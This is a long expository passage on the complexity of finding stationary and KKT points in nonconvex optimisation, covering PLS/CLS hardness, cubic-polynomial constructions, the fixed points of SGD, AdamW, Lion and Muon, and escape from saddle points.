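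Checking whether a point is stationary, by contrast, takes one gradient computation. With constraints, one must also find the multipliers in the KKT conditions, a linear programming problem that can be solved in polynomial time. Murty and Kabadi concluded that a suitable goal is "a descent sequence converging to a KKT point". They wanted descent because they expected a point reached by lowering the loss to be a local minimum more often than one found by solving the KKT conditions alone.

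### Problems that always have a solution

It is easy to check whether a point is a KKT point. On a bounded region given by linear inequalities, one always exists, because a continuous loss has a minimum there and that minimum is a KKT point. Problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check are called total search problems. They cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. To measure how hard they are, complexity theorists group them by the argument that guarantees a solution.

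One such group is PLS, short for polynomial local search. A PLS problem has 2ⁿ numbered states and a short program that assigns each state a value and one neighbour. The task is to find a state whose assigned neighbour does not have a lower value. Such a state must exist because the value cannot keep falling through finitely many states. Moving from neighbour to neighbour until the value stops falling leads to a solution, but may pass through exponentially many states.

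In PPAD, the states form a graph with arrows. Each state has at most one arrow in and at most one out, and we know one state with an arrow out and none in. The path from it must end somewhere, and the task is to find that end or the end of another path. Again the path may be exponentially long. Many problems of finding a fixed point of a continuous map, or a Nash equilibrium of a game, are complete for PPAD, meaning they are as hard as any problem in the class.

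Finding a point where gradient descent on a bounded region stops is a problem in both PLS and PPAD. It is in PLS because the iterates can be treated as states, with the loss as the quantity to reduce and the next iterate as the suggested neighbour. It is in PPAD because the update, followed by a projection back into the region, is a continuous map from the region to itself, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a map has a fixed point. Fearnley and colleagues proved that the problem is as hard as any problem that lies in both classes, even when the region is the unit square. With one weight it is easy, because bisection finds a solution.

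Their result also showed that a third class, CLS (continuous local search), equals the overlap of PPAD and PLS, so finding a KKT point on a bounded region is complete for CLS. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, who introduced CLS in 2011, had conjectured that it was smaller than the overlap.

There are two reasons to believe that CLS contains hard problems. First, if we take one hard problem from PPAD and one from PLS, the task of solving either of them lies in both classes, so a fast algorithm for CLS would always solve at least one of the two. Second, some cryptographic assumptions imply that CLS is hard, including one about Learning With Errors, a problem that several modern encryption schemes rely on.

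The losses in that proof come from arithmetic circuits and can be very contrived. But *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* (Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues, 2023) shows that finding a KKT point is CLS-complete even for an explicit quadratic function on the box [0,1]ⁿ, where the number of variables can grow. Without the box, finding a stationary point of a quadratic function only requires solving linear equations, because its gradient is linear.

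Their proof makes a quadratic function imitate a circuit, and a toy version shows the main idea. Suppose a circuit computes x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and then x₄ = −2x₃, and we want to minimise its output x₄ over x₁ and x₂ in [0,1]. Let x₃ and x₄ range freely and take

p = (x₃ − x₁ − x₂)² + δ(x₄ + 2x₃)² + δ²x₄

for a small positive δ. Setting the partial derivative with respect to x₄ to zero gives x₄ + 2x₃ = −δ/2. Doing the same for x₃ gives x₃ − x₁ − x₂ = δ². So the circuit's equations hold up to small errors, and those errors turn out to be useful. The partial derivative of p with respect to x₁ is −2δ², which is δ² times the derivative of the circuit's output. In effect, the errors carry the gradient backwards through the circuit, as backpropagation does in a neural network. A KKT point of p must therefore have x₁ = x₂ = 1, the correct answer for the circuit.

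A circuit with only linear steps would be easy to solve. The full proof gets nonlinear steps from the box constraints, which clip every value to [0, 1].

### Removing the walls makes the problem harder

Most network training has no constraints on the weights. In *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, Hollender and Zampetakis (2023) proved that this case is harder than the constrained one, contrary to what one would expect. Finding an ε-stationary point of a smooth, bounded function on the whole plane, or in any higher fixed dimension, is complete for PLS, which contains CLS. An algorithm for the unconstrained problem can also solve the constrained one, but no efficient conversion exists in the other direction if the algorithms can only query the function.

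This is because an algorithm can also stop on a boundary, at KKT points where the gradient is not zero. The open plane has no such points, so the algorithm has to continue until the gradient is small. Hollender and Zampetakis build their hard functions by repeating a square pattern across the plane, which leaves no edge to stop at. The pattern has a lowest and a highest point, both stationary. They arrange it so that every stationary point lies in one of two small areas, and finding one solves a PLS-complete problem.

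The number of queries also differs. For L-smooth functions of two variables, the best deterministic algorithms need on the order of 1/ε queries on the plane and 1/√ε on the square. Ignoring constants, that is a million queries versus a thousand at ε = 10⁻⁶. If the Hessian also changes at a limited rate, a method by Zhou and colleagues needs only about ε^(−1/3) queries on the square, or a hundred at the same ε, while the order on the plane remains 1/ε.

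A box may contain no point where the gradient is small in the ordinary sense, so searching for one is a different problem. For functions given by a program, it is as hard as any search problem in NP, even for a fixed ε.

### Counting the digits of ε

Gradient descent finds an ε-stationary point within 2LΔ/ε² steps, but the problem can still be hard because the hardness result measures the size of ε by its number of digits. The gradient descent bound is polynomial in 1/ε but exponential in the number of digits. With L = Δ = 1, for example, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ can be written with ten decimal places, but the bound is 2 × 10²⁰ steps, and each further decimal place multiplies it by a hundred.

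In complexity theory, a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem must take a number of steps polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy. Repeatedly halving an interval does this for one weight, and many algorithms for convex problems do it in any dimension. The completeness results imply that no algorithm does it for nonconvex losses in general, unless every problem in CLS, or in PLS for the unconstrained case, can be solved in polynomial time. For quadratic functions on a box, an algorithm from 1998 finds an ε-KKT point in time only slightly more than proportional to 1/ε, but the result of Fearnley and colleagues makes it unlikely that any algorithm's running time grows only logarithmically in 1/ε.

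The hardness disappears at moderate precision. If 1/ε, L and Δ are all at most polynomial in the size of the problem, gradient descent finds an ε-stationary point in polynomial time, however many weights there are. Someone training a network might want a gradient norm of 0.01 but would have little use for one of 10⁻³⁰, so these results don't rule out training to ordinary accuracy, provided that L and Δ are also moderate.

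### Cubic polynomials, where even rough answers are hard

Ahmadi and Hall drop that condition and use explicit cubic polynomials as losses. Finding even a rough approximation to a stationary point of these polynomials is NP-hard.

Two small examples contain the main idea:

w(x² − 1) and w(x² + 1).

The partial derivative with respect to w is x² − 1 for the function w(x² − 1) and x² + 1 for the function w(x² + 1). The first function is stationary at x = 1, w = 0. The second has a gradient of length at least 1 everywhere, because x² + 1 = 0 has no real solution. Whether a point with a small gradient exists thus depends on whether an equation has a solution, and a system of quadratic equations can encode an NP-complete problem.

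Ahmadi and Hall encode the clique problem as a search for a stationary point of a cubic polynomial. Each vertex of a graph gets a variable that must be 1 or −1, where 1 means the vertex is in the clique. One equation fixes the number of ones, and further equations forbid choosing two vertices that aren't joined by an edge. Multiplying each equation's left side by its own new variable w and adding the products gives the polynomial. If the clique exists, the polynomial has a stationary point with all coordinates in {−1, 0, 1}. If it doesn't, the squared gradient norm is at least 1 everywhere. Using K copies of the w variables raises this lower bound to K, so even an algorithm with a large error could reveal whether the clique exists.

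At the origin, the gradient norm of a cubic polynomial in n variables is at most √n times the largest coefficient. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a point where the gradient norm is at most n^(1/2 − η) times the largest coefficient, for any fixed η > 0, so no efficient method can do much better in general than returning the origin. If the coefficients can be exponentially large, then under the same assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a gradient norm of at most 2ⁿ.

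For other cubic polynomials, just writing down a stationary point takes too long. Ahmadi and Hall construct a family with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 whose stationary points must satisfy x₁ = 1 and xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ² + 1 for half of the variables. The sequence begins 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, 458330, and the number of digits roughly doubles at each step. With 80 variables, the fortieth number has nearly 100 billion digits. Even if we accept any point with a gradient norm of at most √n/4, the number of digits needed still grows exponentially with n.

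These results don't contradict the theorem about gradient descent, because the polynomials violate both of its assumptions. A polynomial of degree three has no lower bound, so Δ is infinite. On w(x² + 1), gradient descent can lower the loss forever without reaching a point where the gradient norm is below 1. The second derivatives also grow with the weights, so no constant L bounds them everywhere.

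Ahmadi and Hall then restore the lower bound on the loss by using polynomials of degree six. These always have ε-stationary points, but finding one within distance 2ⁿ of the origin is still NP-hard at about the same relative accuracy as before. It remains so even when an exact stationary point with every coordinate equal to −1, 0 or 1 is guaranteed to exist. If there is no clique, the gradient norm is above 1 everywhere within that distance. A path of steepest descent from the origin must then leave the region, and the loss falls by more than 2ⁿ on the way. Δ is therefore finite but exponentially large, which makes the bound of 2LΔ/ε² steps exponentially large too.

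Another of their constructions concerns the search for a point close to an exact stationary point. In its simplest form, the loss is

e^w(x² − 1)².

Every stationary point has x = 1 or x = −1, and all of them are global minima. An algorithm can make the gradient arbitrarily small by lowering w, without solving the equation for x. When a hard system of equations replaces x² − 1 = 0, getting close to an exact stationary point becomes NP-hard, even though the loss has a lower bound and no stationary points other than global minima.

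The results affect optimisation methods that use higher derivatives. At each step, Newton's method approximates the loss by a quadratic function and finds a stationary point of it by solving a linear system. The obvious extension, a cubic approximation, could require solving an NP-hard problem at each step, so practical higher-order methods have to choose their steps in a more elaborate way.

A typical training loss is far from these extremes in at least one respect, because it starts at a modest value and cannot go below zero. A classifier that initially gives each of 1,000 classes the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of log 1,000, so Δ is at most about 6.9. It is less clear whether a moderate L bounds the curvature along the path of training, since the curvature can grow with the weights even in the two-weight network.

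### The assumptions behind the hardness results

The bounds on the number of queries are unconditional. The NP-hardness and coNP-hardness results exclude polynomial-time algorithms only if P and NP differ, which is unproven. The hardness results for PLS and CLS need the separate assumption that these classes contain problems without polynomial-time algorithms.

Researchers have often made a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to estimate how long an NP-hard problem must take. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially in n. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly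 than n. One of the AI company's models found the algorithm, and the paper gives a formal proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

Any claim that finding minima or stationary points takes exponential time is therefore unsupported if it relies on this hypothesis. The hardness results of Murty and Kabadi, Hollender and Zampetakis, Ahmadi and Hall, and Fearnley and colleagues do not rely on it. The refutation leaves P versus NP open, because a subexponential running time such as 2^√n still grows faster than every polynomial.

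It also gives no faster way to solve such problems in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that a second algorithm, which OpenAI announced the same month, amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

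## Are stationary points the same as the points where optimisers stop?

The stationary points are exactly the fixed points of gradient descent with exact gradients, meaning the points that an update leaves unchanged. This holds for any positive step size η, because the update x − η∇f(x) equals x exactly when ∇f(x) is zero. But gradient descent cannot settle at every stationary point, and with minibatch noise the minima usually stop being fixed points. Optimisers such as AdamW can also stop where the gradient of the loss is far from zero.

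### Fixed points under constraints

Projected gradient descent takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point of the feasible set C. If C is closed and convex, the fixed points of this update are the KKT points.

The proof needs one fact about nearest points. A point p of C is the nearest one to y exactly when (y − p)·(z − p) ≤ 0 for every z in C. If the product were positive for some z, a short move from p towards z would stay in C, by convexity, and would end closer to y. Conversely, if the product is never positive, then

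‖y − z‖² = ‖y − p‖² − 2(y − p)·(z − p) + ‖z − p‖² ≥ ‖y − p‖²,

so no z is closer to y than p is.

A point x is fixed if it is the nearest point of C to x − η∇f(x). Putting p = x and y = x − η∇f(x) into the condition and dividing by −η gives

∇f(x)·(z − x) ≥ 0 for every z in C.

At a constrained stationary point, no move within the feasible set C lowers the loss to first order. The KKT conditions express this, provided that a constraint qualification holds if the constraints are curved.

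In the box where both weights lie between 0 and ½, the gradient at the corner (½, ½) is (−0.375, −0.375). A gradient step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (0.5375, 0.5375), and the projection returns them to the corner. The projection subtracts 0.0375 from each weight, which is the step size times the multiplier 0.375.

In practice, an algorithm stops when its steps barely change the iterate or barely lower the loss. Fearnley and colleagues consider both rules for projected gradient descent on a bounded region with linear constraints. One rule stops the algorithm when the next step would lower the loss by less than ε, and the other when the next iterate is within ε of the current one. Finding a point that satisfies either rule is computationally equivalent to finding an approximate KKT point, with suitably adjusted tolerances. The adjustment matters because an unconstrained step has length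 η‖∇f(x)‖, where η is the step size. With η = 0.0001, a gradient of length 1 moves the weights by only 0.0001 per step.

### Minima that repel

Whether a fixed point attracts nearby iterates depends on the step size. Take a stationary point x* and start a small displacement d away from it. The gradient there is about Hd, where H is the Hessian at x*, so one step turns d into about

(I − ηH)d.

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh. The displacement shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, that is, if 0 < h < 2/η.

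If h is negative, the factor is larger than 1, so gradient descent moves away from a saddle in that direction. If h = 0, the factor is 1 and the linear approximation predicts no movement in that direction. If h is larger than 2/η, the factor is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, except from special starting points such as the minimum itself.

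In the two-weight network, the sharpness at a minimum is a² + b². At (1, 1) it is 2, so the minimum is stable for step sizes below 1. At (3, ⅓) it is about 9.11, so the step size must be below about 0.22. At (100, 0.01) the limit is about 0.0002.

With a step size of 0.25, the minimum (3, ⅓) is unstable. A run from (3, 0.34) starts with a loss of 0.0002, but the product ab then swings above and below 1 by growing amounts, and after 17 steps the loss has risen to about 0.37. The swings then die down, and the run converges to a different minimum near (2.56, 0.39), where the sharpness is about 6.7, below the threshold of 2/0.25 = 8. The swings cause this move because each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so the weights become more equal in size while ab is away from 1, and minima with more equal weights are flatter.

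Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, describe a similar mechanism for general losses. As the iterates swing along the sharpest direction, the third-order term of the loss pushes the weights towards lower sharpness until the swings shrink. Under certain conditions, including that only one eigenvalue reaches the threshold, they prove that gradient descent stays close to the path of projected gradient descent on the same loss with sharpness constrained to at most 2/η. But the loss can have a nonzero gradient at a KKT point of this constrained problem, in which case gradient descent keeps oscillating around that point.

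### Minibatch noise

SGD with a constant step size stays at a point only if every minibatch it might draw has zero gradient there. It isn't enough for the minibatch gradients to average to zero.

Suppose the two-weight network has two training examples, both with input 1, with targets 0.9 and 1.1. The average loss is ½(ab − 1)² + 0.005, which has the same stationary points as before. At the minimum (1, 1), the gradients for the two examples are (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1). If SGD uses one example at a time with a step size of 0.1, its next step raises or lowers both weights by 0.01. No minimum is a fixed point of SGD, because ab cannot equal both 0.9 and 1.1. Both gradients are zero only at a = b = 0, so the saddle there is the only fixed point.

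The exception is a network that can fit every training example exactly. If both targets equal 1, for example, both gradients are zero everywhere on the hyperbola, so every minimum is again a fixed point.

Where no minimum is fixed, SGD can instead settle into a stationary distribution. "Stationary" has a different meaning here: the weights keep moving, but one more step leaves their probability distribution unchanged. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) works this out for the loss ½hx² with Gaussian gradient noise of variance σ². Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²σ². In a stationary distribution the variance V must therefore satisfy V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ², which gives

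V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)).

This holds for ηh < 2, the same threshold as for exact gradients, and V grows without limit as ηh approaches 2. With h = σ = 1, the weight's standard deviation is about 0.23 at a step size of 0.1 and about 0.07 at 0.01.

The average squared gradient is h²V, or about 0.053 at a step size of 0.1. In a long run, the convergence theorem for SGD bounds this average by its noise term, Lησ², which is 0.1 here, less than twice the true value.

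*Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2017) extends this picture to strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. For a step size η below 2/L, the distribution of the weights converges exponentially fast to a unique stationary distribution, whatever the starting point. The weights then keep fluctuating, typically at a distance of order √η from the minimum. Averaging the iterates removes the fluctuation, but if the loss isn't quadratic, the average is still off by an amount proportional to η. Doubling the average from a run with step size η and subtracting the average from a run with step size 2η cancels most of this error.

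Later work relaxes some assumptions about the noise and the minimum. Seo (2026), in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD*, shows that the stationary distribution is close to Gaussian for strongly convex losses even if the noise at successive steps is dependent. The distribution is generally not Gaussian at flatter minima, where the loss grows as a higher power of the distance from the minimum than the square, according to *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026). Most training code reshuffles the data before each full pass instead of drawing each batch independently. *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) proves that a randomly perturbed version of this procedure also has a unique stationary distribution when the weights are observed once per pass.

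A nonconvex loss can have many minima, and SGD can move between them. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) shows that SGD spends exponentially more time near stationary points than elsewhere. Each connected set of stationary points has an energy, and the time SGD spends near the set falls exponentially with that energy divided by the step size. The step size therefore acts like temperature in statistical physics. The energy depends on the noise as well as the loss, so the region where SGD spends most of its time may not contain the global minimum. For every set of saddles or maxima, there is some set of local minima that SGD visits exponentially more often.

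Their theorem assumes that the noise acts in every direction at every point, which is false for the network with targets 0.9 and 1.1. That network's noise always points along (b, a) and vanishes at the origin, which is the saddle, so a run that starts there never leaves.

### Sign descent with weight decay

If the gradient stays constant, the ratio that Adam computes from its two running averages is 1 or −1 for each weight, depending on the sign of the partial derivative. A simplified model of Adam therefore uses only the signs. AdamW adds decoupled weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ at each step, separately from the gradient. Combining the two gives

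xᵢ → xᵢ − η(sign(gᵢ) + λxᵢ),

where gᵢ is the partial derivative of the loss with respect to the weight xᵢ.

At a fixed point, λxᵢ = −sign(gᵢ) for every weight. If gᵢ is not zero, then xᵢ is either 1/λ or −1/λ, and moving it further from zero would lower the loss. This is the KKT condition for a weight at the bound |xᵢ| ≤ 1/λ, with multiplier |gᵢ|. If gᵢ = 0, then xᵢ = 0, which lies within the bound. Every fixed point is therefore a KKT point of the original loss with this bound on each weight.

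The converse holds only if we let sign(0) stand for any number between −1 and 1. With λ = ½, for example, the bound is 2. At the minimum (1, 1) the gradient is zero, but weight decay still pulls both weights down. Once they fall below 1, the gradient term pushes them back up. A run with a small constant step size therefore hovers around (1, 1). The gradient term pushes each weight up about three times for every time it pushes it down, so the gradient's sign averages −½, which cancels the weight decay. The smaller the step size, the closer the run stays to (1, 1).

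A single equation tests for KKT points within the bound:

|g₁| + … + |gₙ| + λ(x₁g₁ + … + xₙgₙ) = 0.

Each weight contributes a term |gᵢ| + λxᵢgᵢ, which cannot be negative while |xᵢ| ≤ 1/λ. The term is zero only if gᵢ = 0 or the weight is at the bound and a gradient step would push it past. The sum of these terms, called the KKT score, replaces the gradient norm in convergence theorems for these optimisers.

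Sign descent with weight decay is also an old algorithm in disguise. We can rewrite its update as

x → (1 − ηλ)x + ηλ·(−sign(g)/λ).

The point −sign(g)/λ is a corner of the box of allowed weights where a linear approximation of the loss is lowest. Each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way to that corner, which is the Frank–Wolfe method from 1956. If ηλ is at most 1, weights that start in the box never leave it.

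### The contrast with L2 regularisation

Weight decay has a different effect in ordinary gradient descent. The update x − η(∇f(x) + λx) is gradient descent on the loss plus an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖x‖². At a fixed point ∇f(x) = −λx, so the penalty affects every nonzero weight, whereas the bound 1/λ does not affect a minimum inside it.

For the two-weight network with λ = ½, the L2 penalty moves the best weights to about (0.71, 0.71) or their negatives, where the original loss is 0.125. Under the bound of 2, the perfect solution (1, 1) remains a KKT point. With λ = 2, the L2-regularised loss has only one stationary point, the origin, where the original loss is ½, while sign descent has a fixed point at (½, ½), the corner from the box example, where the loss is about 0.28.

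The two values of λ are not directly comparable, because the effect of the L2 penalty depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 makes an L2 penalty with the same λ almost irrelevant, but it does not change the signs of the gradient or the KKT points under the bound. Adam with L2 regularisation adds λx to the gradient before normalising it, so its fixed points, unlike AdamW's, are stationary points of the regularised loss.

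### AdamW

The result for sign descent carries over to AdamW under some conditions. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW converges to a point, that point is a KKT point of the problem of minimising the loss with every weight at most 1/λ in absolute value. They assume exact gradients, a continuously differentiable loss, β₁ ≤ β₂ < 1, and step sizes that never increase and have an infinite sum. If the loss is also convex, the limit minimises the loss within that bound.

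The infinite sum rules out runs that stop only because their steps have become too short. If the weights converge, the weighted average of the normalised gradients must then cancel the weight decay, since otherwise the weights would keep moving. A single normalised gradient in Adam can exceed 1 in size, so the main technical step in the proof is to bound the average. Xie and Li also give an example with β₁ > β₂ where AdamW converges to a point outside the bound.

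The theorem does not establish that AdamW converges, or how fast. Xie and Li trained a small two-layer transformer on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, with exact gradients and λ = 1 or 2. With β₁ = β₂ = 0.99, for instance, AdamW kept the largest weight within about 1/λ, while under Adam without weight decay it kept growing. But with the default values 0.9 and 0.999, AdamW's weights exceeded the bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only runs that converge. Their bound for finite runs requires ηλ to be much smaller than 1 − β₂ when β₁ and β₂ differ, and in this run ηλ was larger.

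Noise also changes where AdamW settles. If a weight's minibatch gradient has mean g and standard deviation s, Adam's denominator is about √(g² + s²), so the average update is smaller than 1 in size. As Xie and Li point out, the weights are then unlikely to reach 1/λ. A rough calculation gives the balance as

λx ≈ −g/√(g² + s²).

When the noise dominates, this is close to g + λs·x = 0, the stationarity condition for an L2 penalty of strength λs on that weight. In noisy training, AdamW may therefore behave more like L2 regularisation than the theorem for exact gradients suggests.

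### Lion and Muon

The Lion optimiser updates weights using the sign of a weighted sum of the current gradient and a running average of past gradients, and then applies decoupled weight decay. *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that Lion's target has the same bound of 1/λ on the size of every weight. In the paper's continuous-time analysis, weights outside the bound approach it exponentially fast. Inside it, a function that combines the loss with the running average keeps decreasing, although the loss itself may rise at times. When Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier with λ = 10, all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps.

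*Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (Dong, Li and Lin, 2024) adds a rate for noisy gradients, under the same assumptions about smoothness and noise as Ghadimi and Lan made for SGD. If the weights start within the bound, and the step size and momentum settings are scaled suitably with the planned number of steps K, the average expected KKT score is at most of order √n·K^(−1/4) for n weights. This is the SGD rate up to the factor √n.

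They also show that a short run may never reach the constraint. If ηλ ≤ 1/(2K) and every weight starts within half the bound, no weight exceeds three quarters of the bound in K steps. The theorem then guarantees a small ordinary gradient at the same rate.

Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. Muon takes a running average of the gradient matrix and replaces every nonzero singular value of this average with 1, at least approximately, which is the matrix version of taking a sign. With decoupled weight decay, the corresponding constraint is that the weight matrix's largest singular value, called its spectral norm, is at most 1/λ.

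Muon's bound on the spectral norm can be much stricter than AdamW's bound on each weight. With λ = 1, AdamW's constraint allows a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of ones, whose spectral norm is 1,000, while Muon's allows a spectral norm of at most 1. In the two-weight network, each layer is a 1-by-1 matrix, so the two constraints are the same.

Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that with exact gradients the smallest KKT score in T steps is at most of order 1/√T. They assume an L-smooth loss, initial weights that satisfy the norm constraint, and a step size proportional to 1/√T. With noisy gradients, the bound on the score has an extra term proportional to the noise level σ divided by the square root of the batch size, and more steps do not reduce it. The paper also states that the weights converge to a KKT point as the noise vanishes, but the proof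 is invalid because it infers convergence from the steps shrinking to zero, and such steps can still add up to an infinite distance.

Sfyraki and Wang derived the same constraint in a different way in 2025. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) explains that they showed Muon with decoupled weight decay is a Frank–Wolfe method with noisy gradients, where the constraint set is the matrices of bounded spectral norm instead of the box.

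### Layers whose scale does not matter

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. If such a layer directly follows a layer of weights x, multiplying x by a positive constant leaves the network's output unchanged. The gradient g of the loss with respect to x is then orthogonal to x (x·g = 0).

For AdamW's constrained problem, the layer's part of the KKT score reduces to the sum of the |gᵢ|. This sum is zero only if g is zero, so the bound creates no new stopping points in that layer. For gradient descent with weight decay, a fixed point would need g = −λx. Taking the inner product with x gives 0 = −λ‖x‖², because g·x = 0. So even with exact gradients, gradient descent with weight decay can have a fixed point only where every weight in the layer is zero.

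The length of x can still reach a balance. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025), the calculation goes as follows. Each step of weight decay reduces ‖x‖² by about 2ηλ‖x‖², while the gradient step, at right angles to x, adds η²‖g‖². The two cancel when

‖g‖/‖x‖ = √(2λ/η).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the ratio is about 0.045. The weights stay the same length but keep changing direction, and the gradient does not go to zero.

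## Does gradient descent avoid saddle points?

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that, under mild conditions, gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle. But their theorem doesn't limit how long a run can stay near one, and on some losses it stays for exponentially many steps. Adding a little random noise at the right moments removes most of this delay. Noise does not solve the harder problem of saddles where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

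### Why strict saddles repel

Close to a strict saddle, any displacement along a direction of negative curvature grows with each step. In the two-weight network we can follow this exactly, because a step of gradient descent changes the sum and the difference of the weights separately:

a + b → (a + b)(1 + η(1 − ab)),
a − b → (a − b)(1 − η(1 − ab)).

If a = −b at the start, the sum a + b stays zero. For a small enough step size, the difference a − b shrinks, so the run converges to the saddle at the origin. From any other start near the origin, the sum grows at every step until the weights have moved away from the saddle. With a step size of 0.1, a run from (0.5, −0.499) first moves toward the saddle, but the sum grows from 0.001 by about 10% per step, and by step 75 the loss is below 0.3. Making the initial sum ten times smaller adds only about 24 steps.

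For a general loss, Lee and colleagues use the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems. The theorem implies that all runs that stay close to a given strict saddle forever start on a single smooth surface through it. The surface has one dimension for each nonnegative eigenvalue of the Hessian at the saddle. Since a strict saddle has at least one negative eigenvalue, the surface has fewer dimensions than the space and therefore zero volume. In the two-weight network, the surface is the line a = −b.

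The theorem covers only a neighbourhood of the saddle, but a random start can be anywhere. A run that converges to the saddle must land on the surface after some number of steps T, so its starting point is in the set that T steps map into the surface. If the loss is L-smooth and η < 1/L, that set also has zero volume. One step cannot take two different points x and y to the same place, because their gradients would have to differ by ‖x − y‖/η, which is more than L‖x − y‖. The update therefore has an inverse, which is also smooth, and smooth maps take sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. The union of these sets over T = 0, 1, 2, … still has zero volume.

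The starting point must be drawn from a distribution with a density. Setting all weights to zero doesn't meet this condition, and in the two-weight network it starts the run exactly on the saddle. To conclude that a run ends at a local minimum, one also has to know that the run converges and that every saddle is strict.

The original proof handles one saddle at a time, so it works only if there are at most countably many saddles. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) removed this restriction, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument to mirror descent, block coordinate descent and other methods. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) covers updates that change one randomly chosen weight at a time.

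The two-weight loss is not L-smooth, and a large step can move a distant point onto the line a = −b, from which the run converges to the saddle. With η = 0.1, for example, the first step from (4, 2.75) lands on (1.25, −1.25). Every point with ab = 11 lands on the line in one step at this step size, but these points form a curve, which has no area. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) proves, without assuming L-smoothness, that such starting points have zero volume for almost every constant step size. It proves the same for a modified line search. A line search picks each step size by trying smaller and smaller values until the loss falls enough, and the modified version tries the previous step size first when the gradient is small.

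### Exponentially long delays

Du, Lee and colleagues construct a smooth loss in d dimensions on which gradient descent must pass d saddles in a row before it reaches a local minimum (*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, 2017). From a uniformly random start in the cube [−1,1]^d, gradient descent with a step size of at most 1/L is still a constant distance from every local minimum after a number of steps exponential in d.

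Each saddle has a different escaping coordinate. While gradient descent is leaving the first saddle, the escaping coordinates for later saddles shrink towards zero, because the loss curves upwards along them. It can't leave the second saddle until the next coordinate has grown back. Suppose that a coordinate shrinks by half at each step before its saddle is reached, and then grows by half at each step. Each halving takes about 1.7 steps to undo, so each further saddle makes the whole run about 2.7 times as long. If leaving the first saddle takes 10 steps, getting past twenty saddles takes more than a billion steps.

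The gradient is tiny while the run is slowly escaping a saddle point, so the run meets the usual convergence theorem's guarantee long before it reaches a useful point. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) shows that this slow escape can happen even in two dimensions.

### Perturbed gradient descent

The remedy in Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, is to add noise only when the gradient is small. Their algorithm works as follows:

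1. Take ordinary gradient steps while the gradient norm is above a threshold g.
2. When it falls to g or below, record the current point and move to a random point within distance r of it.
3. Take T gradient steps without further noise.
4. If the loss is now at least F below its value at the recorded point, return to step 1. Otherwise stop and output the recorded point.

Let ρ be the rate at which the Hessian can change, so that the Hessians at x and y differ by at most ρ‖x − y‖. Up to constants and logarithms, the settings are g = ε, r = ε/L, T = L/√(ρε) and F = √(ε³/ρ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the output is an approximate second-order stationary point: its gradient norm is at most ε and no eigenvalue of its Hessian is below −√(ρε). For n weights and an initial excess loss of Δ, the number of steps is at most of order

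(LΔ/ε²) · log⁴(nLΔ/(ε²δ)).

The first factor is the number of steps ordinary gradient descent needs to find a small gradient. It appears again here because escaping a saddle point lowers the loss by F in T steps, an average of ε²/L per step, which is about the same as the guaranteed decrease from an ordinary step. With L = 10, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, an escape lowers the loss by 0.001 over 100 steps.

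The noise works because gradient descent takes a long time to escape from only a few of the points near a strict saddle. Two runs whose starting points differ only along the escaping direction move apart exponentially fast, so both can stay stuck only if they start extremely close together. The starting points that get stuck therefore form a thin layer, which Jin and colleagues compare to a pancake, and a random point is unlikely to land in it. In the two-weight network, the layer is a narrow band around the line a = −b.

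The logarithmic factor in the bound can be large, although Jin and colleagues describe the escape as "almost for free". For a billion weights, with the values above, Δ = 2 and δ = 0.1, the factor is about 1.5 million, but it grows by only about 30% if the number of weights increases tenfold. The algorithm may also still return a saddle. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee only excludes eigenvalues below −0.1, so the saddle's lowest eigenvalue could be −0.05.

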